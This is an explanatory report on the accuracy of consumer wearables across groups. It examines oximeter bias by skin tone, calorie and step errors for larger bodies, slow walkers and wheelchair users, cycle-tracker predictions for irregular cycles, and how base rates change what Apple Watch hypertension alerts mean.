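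The oxygen findings don't carry over to pulse readings. In EquiOx, the average error in oxygen readings was less negative for patients with dark skin, which means their readings were higher relative to their true oxygen levels, as in the English study. A device that reads too low on average provides a margin of safety, and that margin is smaller for people with dark skin. Their average reading can therefore be closer to the truth even though their low oxygen goes unnoticed more often. A fifth of the readings in EquiOx were too high, and these were more likely to come from patients with dark skin.

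Whether the gap matters clinically also depends on how it is measured. Singh and colleagues estimated that oximeters read 1.27 points too high for dark skin and 0.70 too high for light skin, and judged that this may not be clinically relevant because it is well under 4 points. Martin and colleagues found that neither the average bias nor the accuracy measure used in manufacturing standards captured the differences in missed cases. Missed cases are the better measure for a person deciding whether to call a doctor.

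All five English oximeters tended to read too high at low oxygen levels and too low at high ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. The lung patient from earlier should ring the clinic if the reading drops below 88%. If that patient has dark skin and their true level falls to 87%, the oximeter may well show 89%, and they would not know to ring.

These studies all tested oximeters on very ill people, whose circulation is often poor. Clips like the five English ones shine light through the finger, while a watch measures the light that returns from the wrist. The physics suggests that watches have a similar problem, but the gap in healthy wearers could be smaller or larger than in these studies.

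### An algorithm built for people with obesity

In *Developing and comparing a new BMI inclusive energy expenditure algorithm*, Wei, Romano and colleagues (2025) at Northwestern University tried to fix energy estimates for larger bodies. Their algorithm uses only the movement sensors of a Fossil smartwatch. If it classifies the wearer as sedentary, it assigns one MET, the energy a person uses when sitting quietly. Otherwise, it estimates the METs from the intensity of the wrist movement and the wearer's age, sex, height and weight.

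In the laboratory, 27 people with a body mass index of 30 or more did up to twelve activities for five minutes each, including typing, sweeping, walking at three speeds, squats and push-ups against a door, while a mask measured their energy use. Equipment failed for one person, leaving 26. The researchers tested the algorithm on each participant in turn after training it on all the others.

Over one-minute stretches, the new method's typical error was 0.281 METs, against 0.317 for the best older method designed for that length. For a person who weighs 100 kg, one MET is about 100 kcal an hour, so the improvement is less than 4 kcal an hour. The new method's advantage over some other methods was larger, but at one shorter time window an older method that uses a hip sensor did slightly better. The study compared it with eleven research algorithms, but not with the calorie counts of Apple, Garmin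 or any other maker, so the results don't show that a commercial watch would improve by adopting the new method.

In a second test, 25 other people with obesity wore the watch, a hip sensor and a chest camera for two days of daily life, and 19 of them provided enough data. The researchers report that the new algorithm agreed with the best hip method in 95.03% of 14,045 minutes. They counted a minute as agreement if the difference between the two methods was within 1.96 standard deviations of the average difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall in that range however large they are, so a poor algorithm would get about the same figure.

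Cameras showed what people were doing in the minutes when the two methods disagreed. The new algorithm's values were too low when people walked with a hand in a pocket, carried a bag, pushed a shopping cart or held a phone to their ear, and too high when they sat and scrolled on a phone. The researchers took the true energy use for these minutes from standard tables for each activity, and the new algorithm had a slightly smaller error than the other method (0.294 against 0.309). This comparison is weak because such tables may not fit people with obesity, which is why the researchers had used a breathing mask in the laboratory.

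The algorithm wouldn't solve the problem in Miami. A rider holding the handles of a recumbent bike barely moves their wrists, so an algorithm that relies on wrist movement would probably class that rider as sedentary. Its main contribution may be that its code and data are public, so others can test it and build on it. According to *Millions Rely on Fitness Trackers* (Rehfeldt, 2025), the team planned to release an activity-tracking app later that year.

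### Slow walkers, walking frames and wheelchairs

Wrist step counters also depend on arm swing. Hogue and colleagues found that errors in steady walking are now commonly below 5%, down from as much as 25% before 2017. Most trackers tested between 2015 and 2017 missed steps, especially at low speeds or outdoors, and errors ranged from under 2% to over 26%. Results still vary widely between studies. One found an Apple Watch off by about one step, and another found an average error of 42% for the Apple Watch 2.

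Many older people walk slowly, as do many people with lung disease, arthritis or the effects of a stroke. The review covered healthy people and the general public, so its figure of 5% applies to people who walk at a steady, normal pace. A slow walker whose counter misses a quarter of their steps has to take over 10,600 to reach a default goal of 8,000.

A watch probably undercounts steps for someone using a walking frame. The hand rests on the frame, as it does on a shopping cart in the Northwestern camera footage, so its movement gives little sign of walking. That study measured energy rather than steps, but the cause would be the same. A phone in a trouser pocket or a sensor on the hip or ankle avoids this error. People who use a stick could wear the watch on the free arm, if it swings normally.

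A wheelchair push is a repeated arm movement, so a wrist sensor can detect it in principle. The algorithm has to distinguish pushes from reaching, steering and braking, and it must be trained on data from wheelchair users, whose pushing styles vary. Accuracy in counting steps doesn't predict accuracy in counting pushes. Even with a perfect count, the calorie estimate could still be wrong. Arm exercise usually raises the pulse more than leg exercise does for the same oxygen use, so a formula based on walkers and cyclists would tend to overestimate the calories a wheelchair user burns.

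### Older hearts and irregular ones

Stiffer arteries change the shape of an older person's pulse wave, and some older people have less blood flow in the hands. In the Miami data, agreement between watch and chest strap seemed to fall slightly with age, but no participant was over 50. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2026) sums up 42 earlier reviews. Of the 17 measurements it covers, pulse and the detection of atrial fibrillation had the strongest support. Of the 42 reviews, 25 included people over 65, and 21 included people with heart or circulation problems. This is moderately encouraging, but a review that includes older people doesn't necessarily report the errors in their readings separately.

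Atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, can make a watch show a pulse lower than the true heart rate. The gaps between beats vary, and a beat that comes early may push too little blood to the wrist for the watch to detect, though an electrocardiogram records it. There is good evidence that watches can detect the irregular rhythm, but this doesn't prove that they measure pulse accurately in people who have the condition.

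### The gaps side by side

| Reading | Group | Size of the gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse at rest | Dark skin | No steady trend across skin types | Weak: 19 people with types V and VI, on old devices |
| Pulse in exercise | Dark skin | About two beats on recent watches; possibly a much wider spread | Weak: four people with type V in the newest study |
| Pulse in exercise | Obesity | Reads about one beat higher; errors no larger | Moderate: one controlled study with still wrists |
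| Blood oxygen, fingertip | Dark skin | Reads 0.6 to 1.5 points higher; low oxygen missed 2.3 to 7.1 times as often | Strong for very ill patients, indirect for healthy people and watches |
| Calories in cycling | Higher body fat | Larger errors on all four watches, reaching 50 to 100% or more on some | Moderate: one controlled study of young adults |
| Calories in cycling | Dark skin | None found | Weak: four people with type V, none with type VI |
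| Steps | Slow walkers | Errors of up to about 26% on devices from 2015 to 2017 | Moderate for old devices, weak for current ones |
| Steps | Users of walking frames | Probably an undercount, size unknown | Inference from walking with a still hand |
| Pushes and calories | Wheelchair users | Unknown; calories probably too high | Inference from how the body and the sensors work |
| Pulse | People over 65 or with an irregular rhythm | Unknown; may read too low in atrial fibrillation | Weak: broad reviews and inference |

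## How well do cycle trackers work for people with irregular cycles?

Apps that predict periods and fertile days only by counting days are unreliable for people with irregular cycles. Trackers that also measure body temperature do much better if the wearer ovulates (releases an egg), but researchers have barely tested them on people who often don't. Oura cites research finding that 14 to 25% of women have irregular cycles, meaning cycles shorter than 21 days or longer than 35, or cycles that vary in length by more than seven days.

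### Counting back from the next period

A menstrual cycle runs from the first day of one period to the day before the next, and ovulation divides it into two phases. The calendar method assumes a standard length for the second phase. *Oura Ring as a Tool for Ovulation Detection* (Thigpen, Patel and Zhang, 2025) describes the version that Oura uses as a fallback. It adds the user's typical cycle length to the first day of the last period to predict when the next period will start, then counts back 12 days to find the start of the second phase. It estimates that ovulation occurs the day before that phase begins.

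Suppose a period starts on 1 June and the user's cycles usually last 28 days. The app expects the next period on 29 June and puts ovulation on 16 June. It marks 11 to 16 June as fertile, which covers the day of ovulation and the five days before it, because sperm can survive that long.

If the cycle lasts 40 days, the next period starts on 11 July. With a second phase of 12 days, ovulation happened on 28 June and the fertile days were 23 to 28 June, so the app marked none of them. A couple trying to conceive would have tried at least a week too early, and a couple avoiding pregnancy would have treated the fertile days as safe. From 30 June, the app would also show the period as late, although ovulation was only two days earlier and a test could not yet detect a pregnancy from that cycle.

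Assuming a standard length for the second phase is fairly safe in long cycles. *Real-world menstrual cycle characteristics of more than 600,000 menstrual cycles* (Bull, Rowland and colleagues, 2019) reports that the second phase averaged 12.4 days in cycles of 25 to 30 days and 12.9 days in cycles of 36 to 50 days, while the first phase averaged 15.2 and 26.8 days. Nearly all the extra length comes before ovulation, so an app that counts back from an expected date can't allow for it. In very short cycles, of 15 to 20 days, the second phase averaged only 8 days, so the standard length is wrong there.

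Apps also disagree with each other. *Period tracker applications* (2021) tested ten apps on example users. Of 36 ovulation predictions for four of these users, three were right, nine were a day early and the rest were two to nine days early. For one user, the predicted fertile window lasted from 7 to 16 days, depending on the app.

### How common is a 28-day cycle?

*Plausibility of Menstrual Cycle Apps Claiming to Support Conception* (2018) found that apps estimate a new user's average cycle length from as few as one to three earlier cycles, or ask her what length is typical for her. If they have neither past cycles nor an answer, they assume 28 days.

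Bull and colleagues analysed 612,613 cycles from 124,648 users of Natural Cycles, a fertility app that asks users to take their temperature on waking. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind the app. Only 13% of the cycles (81,605) lasted exactly 28 days. The average was 29.3 days, and 65% lasted between 25 and 30.

These users probably had more regular cycles than the general public. The researchers excluded people who reported polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal condition that often disrupts ovulation. They also excluded the 48% of recorded cycles in which the app detected no ovulation. Most of those had too few temperature readings, but about a quarter had readings on at least half the days. Among all cycles with that many readings, roughly one in five had no detected ovulation. The algorithm probably missed ovulation in some of these cycles, and in others none occurred.

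In *Menstrual cycle length variation by demographic characteristics*, Li, Gibson and colleagues (2023) analysed 165,668 cycles from 12,608 participants in the Apple Women's Health Study. The most common length was 28 days, but the middle 90% of cycles ranged from 22 to 38 days. The table shows how much one person's cycles varied at different ages, and how often a cycle lasted more than 38 days. The last column leaves out cycles shorter than 24 days.

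| Age | Standard deviation of one person's cycle lengths (days) | Cycles longer than 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 5.3 | 9.0% |
| 25–29 | 4.7 | 6.6% |
| 35–39 | 3.8 | 3.2% |
| 45–49 | 5.4 | 5.0% |
| Over 50 | 11.2 | 18.2% |

Even an app that knew a woman's true average cycle length would often predict her next period wrongly. If her cycle lengths followed a bell curve with the spread of the 35–39 group, about a third of her periods would come more than four days before or after the forecast. Differences between group averages are smaller. Cycles were on average 1.6 days longer for Asian participants than for white participants, and 1.5 days longer for people with a body mass index of 40 or more than for those in the healthy range.

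### When the record itself is unclear

Oura shows users how much their cycles vary, calculated as half the median difference in length between consecutive cycles over six months. It counts a variability of three days or less as regular. The result can depend on the order of the cycles. Someone whose last five cycles lasted 28, 29, 28, 30 and 60 days has a variability of less than one day, because only one of the four differences is large. If the 60-day cycle had come third, two differences would be large and the variability would be about eight days.

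A 60-day gap between logged periods may be one long cycle, or it may be two 30-day cycles with a period the user forgot to log. An app that treated every long gap as a forgotten entry would make irregular users look regular. *SkipTrack* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates which gaps contain a forgotten period and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in its results. Researchers have more often decided how to classify doubtful gaps before their analysis and then treated those decisions as certain.

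People with irregular cycles also supply less data. *Characterizing physiological and symptomatic variation in menstrual cycles using self-tracked mobile-health data* covers 378,694 app users. For 7.7% of them, the median difference in length between consecutive cycles was more than nine days, and this group supplied only 3.7% of the cycles. They recorded about 6 cycles each, compared with about 13 for the other users, so a model that gives every cycle equal weight learns about half as much from each of them. Longer cycles probably explain part of the difference, and shorter use of the app may explain the rest.

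### Temperature after ovulation

After ovulation, the hormone progesterone raises body temperature by a few tenths of a degree until around the next period. Oura's algorithm looks for this rise in finger temperature. It removes outlying readings, fills gaps, smooths the curve and searches for a lasting rise of about 0.3 to 0.7 °C. It then compares the result with the periods the user logged. It rejects a detected ovulation if the time from ovulation to the next period would be shorter than 7 days or longer than 17, so population limits affect the temperature method too.

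Thigpen and colleagues, who all worked at Oura, tested the algorithm on 1,155 cycles from 964 users (the article also gives the number as 1,007). They compared its estimated ovulation dates with urine tests for luteinising hormone (LH), which surges shortly before ovulation. The algorithm detected 96.4% of the ovulations, with an average error of 1.26 days, compared with 3.44 days for the calendar method.

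| Cycles | Number | Ovulations detected from temperature | Average error, temperature (days) | Average error, calendar (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–26 days | 176 | 93% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 27–31 days | 662 | 98% | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 32–35 days | 223 | 97% | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 36 days or more | 92 | 90% | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Users whose cycles vary by more than 7 days | 117 | 94% | 1.5 | 6.6 |

The calendar method in this study used each person's own median cycle length rather than 28 days, so the errors of about seven days remained even with the user's history taken into account.

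The researchers report that the ring detected significantly fewer ovulations in short cycles, but not in the longest ones. The result for the longest cycles is probably a mistake. Based on the percentages, the algorithm missed ovulation in about 9 of the 92 longest cycles and 13 of the 662 medium ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

The temperature method also serves a different purpose from the calendar, because temperature rises only after ovulation, when the fertile days are over. In the 40-day example, the ring could have detected the rise a few days after 28 June and moved the expected period to 11 July, which would have explained the late period. But it could not have shown the couple on 23 June that the fertile days were starting.

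Oura has since introduced a neural network, which also makes forecasts. Oura says that, for people with irregular cycles, its ovulation predictions six days ahead are 17% more accurate than before and its period predictions are 21% more accurate. It does not give the errors in days, so users can't tell how far off a forecast might be. New users now get predictions from the first day of their next cycle instead of after 60 nights. Those early predictions presumably rely more on other people's data.

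### People who often do not ovulate

Every cycle in the Oura study had a positive LH test, so it can't show how often the algorithm reports an ovulation that never happened. Thigpen and colleagues say the algorithm is not meant for people who often don't ovulate. They did not ask participants about menstrual disorders, so it is unknown how many had PCOS.

PCOS, now called polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome (PMOS), affects about one in eight women, according to Brown (2026) in *Q&A*. The results may not apply to them, for two reasons. People with PCOS may produce too little progesterone after ovulation, which could make the temperature rise too small to detect. The usual comparison test is also unreliable because their LH can be constantly high or fluctuate, which causes false positives, according to *Digitally Enabled AI-Interpreted Salivary Ferning–Based Ovulation Prediction*. A proper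 trial would need ultrasound scans, which Thigpen and colleagues call the gold standard, or another independent check.

When temperature gives no result, the system in the study uses the calendar method instead. Oura says that people who don't ovulate see no cycle phases but still get period predictions. Users with the most irregular cycles may therefore get the method that works worst for them.

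Some studies have included people whose cycles are irregular or lack ovulation. Zhu, Rothenbühler and colleagues (2021), in *The Accuracy of Wrist Skin Temperature in Detecting Ovulation*, studied 193 cycles, of which 23 had no ovulation. That is too few to estimate precisely how often the sensor reports ovulation when there was none. If the true rate were 20%, there could easily be anything from one to eight false alarms in 23 cycles. *Novel Technique for Confirmation of the Day of Ovulation* compared a skin sensor with a vaginal one in people with ovulation problems. The study had 80 participants and 205 cycles, according to *Effectiveness of menstruation and fertility tracking technology in childbearing women* (2025). Oura and the University of California, San Francisco, have set up a study for people with PCOS or irregular cycles, who wear a ring for about six months and do daily hormone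 tests for part of that time.

Irregularity can also change with age. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Polycystic ovary syndrome and menstrual irregularity mapped by researchers* (2026) reports that the cycles of people with PCOS became more regular between 18 and 40, narrowing the gap with other people. But in *Utilizing a digital cohort to understand the health burden and lifestyle characteristics*, 48.5% of participants with PCOS were not yet regular or had become so only after taking hormones.

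### What users report

Mohan and Jenkins (2025) interviewed 25 current and former app users aged 19 to 38 for *Flowing data*. Some had started tracking because their periods were irregular. Opinions on accuracy were split almost evenly, and the dissatisfied users said their apps did not accommodate different cycle lengths. They prepared for periods that didn't come and began to doubt their health. One became anxious that she might be pregnant. Another stopped recording symptoms because her mood and pain seemed to change to match the predictions. Five participants switched apps or stopped using them because of poor predictions. The interviews were mainly about privacy and the volunteers came from social media, so the study can't show how common these experiences are.

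A record of past cycles is useful even if the forecasts are poor. Participants liked being able to export their data for a doctor, and the dates are medically useful for someone whose periods come every two or three months.

If people with irregular cycles tend to stop using trackers, the remaining data become more regular, and models trained on them will predict more regular cycles. *Motivations for Use, User Experience and Quality of Reproductive Health Mobile Applications* (Kazakoff, Doroshuk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 papers and found that several studies had lost 38 to 70% of their participants.

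### Exact dates for an inexact process

Cedro and Glinkowski (2026), in *Mobile Apps for Women's Physiology Tracking*, reviewed 40 studies in November 2026. They argue that many apps create an "illusion of precision" by conveying more certainty than the biology of ovulation allows, and that users may rely on it when trying to conceive or avoid pregnancy. Only five of the studies gave numerical estimates of prediction accuracy or error. People with irregular cycles were markedly underrepresented, so the published figures mostly describe people with regular cycles. The reviewers want apps to show a range instead of a single date.

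Accuracy percentages can mislead as well. The review lists a study by Mouriki and colleagues of people with regular cycles, in which a wearable identified the fertile window with 88.1% accuracy and the calendar method with 76.8%. If accuracy means the share of days classified correctly, an app that labelled every day infertile would score 79% in a 28-day cycle, because only six days are fertile. In a 40-day cycle it would score 85%. Yet it would be no help to anyone trying to conceive, and anyone relying on it for contraception would risk pregnancy.

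Oura states on its page for clinicians that its algorithm predicts the start of a period within a six-day window, which is more realistic than a single date. But the company now also offers forecasts for 12 months ahead, and errors add up from cycle to cycle. If cycle lengths vary independently around a known average, the typical error after 12 cycles is the standard deviation of one cycle times the square root of 12. That is about 13 days for the 35–39 group in the Apple study and about 19 days for the 45–49 group. Since 19 days is more than half a cycle, a forecast a year ahead is little better than a guess for the older group.

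## Why does the same alert mean different things for different users?

An alert is more likely to be right when the condition is common among people like the user. Suppose a watch warns a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old of high blood pressure, and it has the same error rates in both age groups. Undiagnosed high blood pressure is about three times as common in the older group, so the older person's warning is much more likely to be right. Apple's notification for hypertension, the medical name for lasting high blood pressure, is a good example because regulators in two countries have published its error rates.

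### From a light signal to an alert

The FDA cleared the feature in September 2025 for adults aged 22 or over who have never been diagnosed with hypertension and are not pregnant. The watch looks for signs of hypertension in the light signal from the wrist over 30 days, without measuring blood pressure, and notifies the wearer if it finds them.

Apple (2025) describes the steps. About every two hours, the watch records 60 seconds of the light signal, and it uses the recording only if the motion sensor shows that the wearer is sitting still. A deep learning model then reduces the recording to features, which are numbers that describe the signal. According to the FDA (2025), Apple trained this model on recordings from more than 86,000 people. The recordings weren't labeled with blood pressure, so Apple could use data from far more people than had taken cuff readings. A second, simpler model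 turns the features into a risk score. Apple trained it on data from about 9,800 people who had also measured their blood pressure at home. Finally, the software drops any scores from sleep, averages the rest over the 30 days and compares the average with a threshold.

Apple set the threshold high to keep false alarms rare, so the alert misses more people with hypertension. The score does not take age or weight into account, so a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old with identical signals get identical scores.

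### What the validation found

Sensitivity and specificity describe how accurate this kind of alert is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get an alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't.

Apple enrolled 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension, including some chosen because they had risk factors for it. For 30 days, they wore an Apple Watch and took daily blood pressure readings with a home cuff. Apple counted people as having hypertension if their cuff readings averaged at least 130 mmHg when the heart beats or at least 80 mmHg between beats. Of the 1,863 people with enough data, 585 had hypertension, and the watch alerted 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It sent no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%.

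| Average blood pressure at home | People | Alerted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (below 120/80) | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated (120 to 129, second number below 80) | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension (from 130/80) | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension (from 135/85) | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

The chance of an alert rises steadily with blood pressure, so both headline figures are averages over people with very different chances of getting one. The feature misses 70% of people with stage 1 hypertension and 46% of those with stage 2. More than half of the false alarms went to people with elevated blood pressure, who Apple argues may benefit from talking to a doctor anyway.

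The *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, gives Apple's preset goals as 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A feature that missed seven in ten people with hypertension could therefore have passed.

The meaning of an alert also depends on how doctors define hypertension. By the study's definition, 241 of the 340 alerts (71%) were correct. European guidelines set the threshold for home readings at 135/85, and by that definition only the 281 people with stage 2 had hypertension. They received 151 of the alerts, so 44% would be correct.

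These figures describe the 2025 release. In August, Christoffel reported that the FDA was reviewing an upgrade (*watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better*, 2026). The newest watches, the Series 12 and Ultra 4, may not have hypertension notifications yet, because Apple was still waiting for clearances in September (MacRumors, *Upgrading to Apple Watch Series 12 Could Cost You Hypertension Notifications*, 2026).

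### Who dropped out of the analysis

People with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1% of those enrolled but only 12.2% of those analysed. This implies that about a third of them (roughly 110 of 337) were missing from the analysis, compared with about 14% of everyone else. The share of Black participants fell from 20.4% to 17.2%, which implies that they were about twice as likely as other participants to be missing from it.

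Apple says it excluded people who had too little watch data, too little cuff data or major breaches of the study's rules, but it does not break these reasons down by skin tone. If the main reason was a weak light signal, the published sensitivity is too high for people with dark skin, because it covers only those whose watches worked well enough. If the main reason was missed cuff readings, the exclusions are not evidence about the sensor. The table of participants also has at least one error, because it implies that more women were analysed (1,015) than enrolled (about 961). The other rows therefore deserve some caution.

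Missing data matter outside the study too, because the watch sends no notification when it has collected too little. PMDA's table, whose counts differ slightly from Apple's, includes 83 people with too little data, 15 of whom had hypertension. A user who has received no notification after a month can't tell whether the watch found no signs of hypertension or never had enough recordings to check. Someone with a tremor, whose wrist is rarely still, may have too few recordings for years.

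### How an alert changes the odds

The meaning of an alert depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the user's group before any test. In February 2026, Jordana Cohen and other researchers published a study in the American medical journal *JAMA* that used base rates to calculate what the Apple Watch's hypertension notifications mean for users. The base rates came from a national health survey, according to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. The sample of 3,983 people represented 127 million American adults who could use the feature.

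The survey suggests that 450 of every 1,000 eligible people aged 60 or over have hypertension without knowing it. At a sensitivity of 41.2%, 185 of the 450 get an alert and 265 don't. Of the 550 without hypertension, 42 (7.7%) get a false alarm. So 227 people get an alert, and 185 of them have hypertension, which is a positive predictive value of 81%. Of the 773 who get no alert, 265 (34%) have hypertension.

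In a group of 1,000 people under 30 that includes 140 with hypertension, the watch alerts 58 of the 140 and 66 of the other 860. Only 47% of the alerts are correct, although the feature has the same error rates as before.

Bayes' rule gives the same results in one line. It works with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the alert = odds before × (sensitivity / (1 − specificity))

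The fraction at the end is the positive likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.412 / 0.077 = 5.35, so an alert is 5.35 times as likely in someone with hypertension as in someone without it. For a person under 30, the odds of hypertension before an alert are 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163. Multiplying by 5.35 gives odds of 0.87, a probability of 0.87 / 1.87, or 47%. At 60 or over, an alert raises the odds from 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.818 to 4.38, a probability of 81%. When there is no alert, the likelihood ratio is 0.588 / 0.923 = 0.64, which lowers the odds by only about a third.

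University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High* (2026) gives the results for several groups. The base rate in the last row follows from the other two figures.

| Group | Before | After an alert | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 or over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
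| All eligible adults | about 30% | 69% | 21% |

A 70-year-old who gets no hypertension alert from an Apple Watch is more than twice as likely to have hypertension as a 25-year-old who hasn't turned the feature on. The Star's *Apple Watch blood pressure alert can't replace screening, study shows* (2026) quotes an editorial on the study that called the feature unsuitable for large-scale screening, because a screening test should be good at ruling a disease out. Apple already says that the feature is not a screening test and that users learn during setup that it will miss some people. Both are right, but users can easily forget the setup warning after two years without an alert.

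The base rates for age groups are also averages. A very heavy 28-year-old man whose parents both had hypertension has a base rate well above 14%, so an alert is more likely to be right for him and the absence of one is less reassuring. A 65-year-old man whose doctor found normal blood pressure last month has a base rate far below 45%.

The survey's base rates may not match the watch's error rates exactly, because the survey measures blood pressure at a single examination, while Apple averaged 30 days of home readings. Some people's blood pressure is higher during an examination than at home. Correcting for these differences would not change the general pattern, because hypertension becomes more common with age however researchers measure it.

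Positive predictive values from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* introduced a similar smartwatch system in November 2026. Its positive predictive value was 80.6% in a trial of 196 people, according to Yesil (2026), in *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening*, compared with 70.9% for Apple's. But the published figures imply that 39% of Google's participants had hypertension, against 31% of Apple's. At Apple's base rate, Google's value would be about 75%, so the difference in base rates accounts for over half of the gap.

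### When false alarms repeat

The *JAMA* calculation covers a single 30-day period, but the watch starts a new one as soon as the last one ends. If false alarms were independent from one period to the next, a rate of 7.7% per period would mean that 38% of people without hypertension got at least one false alarm over six periods (1 − 0.923⁶). In a two-year follow-up described in the FDA summary, about 14% of 187 people without hypertension got at least one over six such periods, most of them in the first month.

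False alarms therefore mostly affect a particular group of people, whose pulse waves seem to resemble those of people with hypertension month after month. Other users are fairly unlikely to get one. A false alarm can send someone in the first group to a doctor, who finds nothing, and their next alert may well be false too. For the same reason, a sixth month without an alert is probably much less reassuring than the first. The FDA summary doesn't give the sensitivity over the two years, so it can't be used to calculate how far to trust an alert that comes late.

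### One error rate for everyone?

The *JAMA* researchers applied one sensitivity and one specificity to every group. They list their reliance on Apple's estimates as a limitation, and Apple's results show that the error rates differ by age and body size. After adjustment for other characteristics, sensitivity for people under 60 was 0.69 times that for older people, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. For people with a body mass index of 30 or below, the ratios were 0.67 and 1.06 relative to heavier people. The watch therefore misses a larger share of hypertension cases in younger and lighter people, and gives false alarms to a larger share of older and heavier people who don't have hypertension.

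Apple published these ratios without the underlying percentages, so this example uses invented figures to show how they could affect the *JAMA* results. Suppose sensitivity is 36% for people under 60 and 52% for people 60 or over, and specificity is 94% and 86%, respectively. These figures match Apple's two ratios for age, and they give the published overall figures if about a quarter of the participants were 60 or over.

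| | Same error rates for everyone | Hypothetical error rates by age |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30, after an alert | 47% | 49% |
| Under 30, after silence | 10% | 10% |
| 60 or over, after an alert | 81% | 75% |
| 60 or over, after silence | 34% | 31% |

An alert is still much more likely to mean hypertension at 70 than at 25, and an older person who gets no alert still has nearly a one in three chance of hypertension. But the gap between the age groups after an alert shrinks from 34 percentage points to 26.

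The change matters more to people who have not had an alert yet. In the hypothetical, the watch misses 64% of people under 60 who have hypertension and 48% of older people who have it. A healthy person over 60 has a 14% chance of a false alarm in the first month, compared with 6% for a healthy younger person. Apple's comparison puts everyone under 60 in one group, which could hide an even lower sensitivity in people under 30.

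Apple suggests that older and heavier people may have more advanced disease or blood vessels at higher risk, which would make their signals easier to recognise. The FDA summary calls the difference clinically acceptable because these groups are at higher risk. That reasonably justifies the extra false alarms, since each one does fairly little harm. According to *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026), users who get the alert are asked to check their blood pressure at home for seven days and then see a doctor. But the higher risk in older and heavier people doesn't justify missing cases among younger people, who have the most years ahead in which untreated hypertension can do damage.

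### What adjustment shows and what the user gets

Apple reports that sex, race and skin tone made no clinically meaningful difference to how well the feature worked after adjustment. Adjustment estimates how two groups would compare if they were alike in other ways, in this case age, sex, body mass index, race and blood pressure. Apple gives the example of its Asian participants, who were younger than the others (43 against 51 on average) and leaner (a body mass index of 27.7 against 30.9). It concludes that the feature worked as well for them as for anyone else after adjusting for these differences.

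A difference between racial groups can disappear after adjustment for age and still affect the people in them. Suppose an alert catches 30% of people with hypertension who are under 60 and 50% of those who are older, whatever their race. Among people with hypertension, 80% of group A and 40% of group B are under 60. The alert then catches 34% of those in group A (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50) and 42% of those in group B. Adjusting for age removes this difference completely, but the alert still misses 66% of people with hypertension in group A, compared with 58% in group B.

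The adjusted figure helps engineers find the cause of the gap. If the gap disappears after adjusting for age, an algorithm that recognises early hypertension in younger people might close it, but a sensor that works better on certain skin won't. The unadjusted figure describes what happens to users. If the watch misses hypertension in a lean woman of 43, it doesn't help her that it would probably have caught the same condition in a heavier woman of 65.

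Apple's evidence for equal performance is also weaker than its summary suggests. After adjustment, the sensitivity for non-Asian participants was still 1.42 times that for Asian participants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.35. Apple treats any interval that includes 1 as showing no significant difference, and describes the two groups as "on par". But the interval also includes ratios above 2, so the feature could be more than twice as good at finding hypertension in non-Asian people. The interval is wide because the analysis had only about 200 Asian participants, of whom probably fewer than 65 had hypertension.

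If 1.42 is right, the watch detects hypertension in roughly 30% of the Asian users who have it. PMDA relied on this American study to approve the feature for Japan, where nearly all users are Asian. It required Apple to make sure that users and doctors understand what the feature can do.

The results for dark skin are similar but closer to equal. Sensitivity was 1.11 times as high for the four lighter skin types as for the two darkest, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.47. This interval rules out a very large gap among the people analysed, but it doesn't account for those who dropped out.

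Two other differences were significant by Apple's test, but Apple discusses neither in its text. Hispanic participants with hypertension were 1.41 times as likely to get an alert as others (1.07 to 1.88), and specificity was slightly higher for people who were not white. Apple made 16 comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance even if the feature worked identically for everyone. The study seems to have established the differences by age and body size but to have been too small to settle the others.

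### Equal errors or equal meaning

If base rates differ between groups, an alert generally cannot have the same error rates in every group and also mean the same thing in every group, though fairness may seem to require both. Mathematicians and computer scientists proved versions of this result in 2016, during a dispute over software that American courts used to predict who would reoffend.

The proof is short. Call the base rate in a group p, the sensitivity s and the false alarm rate f (which is 1 minus the specificity). Of all the people in the group, a share s × p get a correct alert and a share f × (1 − p) get a false one. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an alert is right:

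odds that an alert is right = (s / f) × (p / (1 − p))

If two groups have the same s and f but different base rates, s / f is the same for both but p / (1 − p) is not, so the odds of having the condition after an alert differ. The exceptions are an alert that never gives a false alarm (f = 0) and one that never catches anybody (s = 0). The odds when there is no alert are ((1 − s) / (1 − f)) × (p / (1 − p)), so they differ too, and the only useful exception is an alert that misses nobody (s = 1). When base rates differ, an alert with equal error rates can therefore mean the same in both groups, whether or not it sounds, only if it is perfect.

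Suppose Apple wanted an alert to be right 70% of the time at every age, while still catching 41.2% of people with hypertension. By the formula, the false alarm rate would have to be 2.9% for people under 30 and 14.4% for people of 60 or over. Healthy older people would get false alarms about five times as often as healthy young people. With the present signal, Apple could reach 2.9% only by raising the threshold for young users, and the watch would then catch fewer than 41.2% of those with hypertension.

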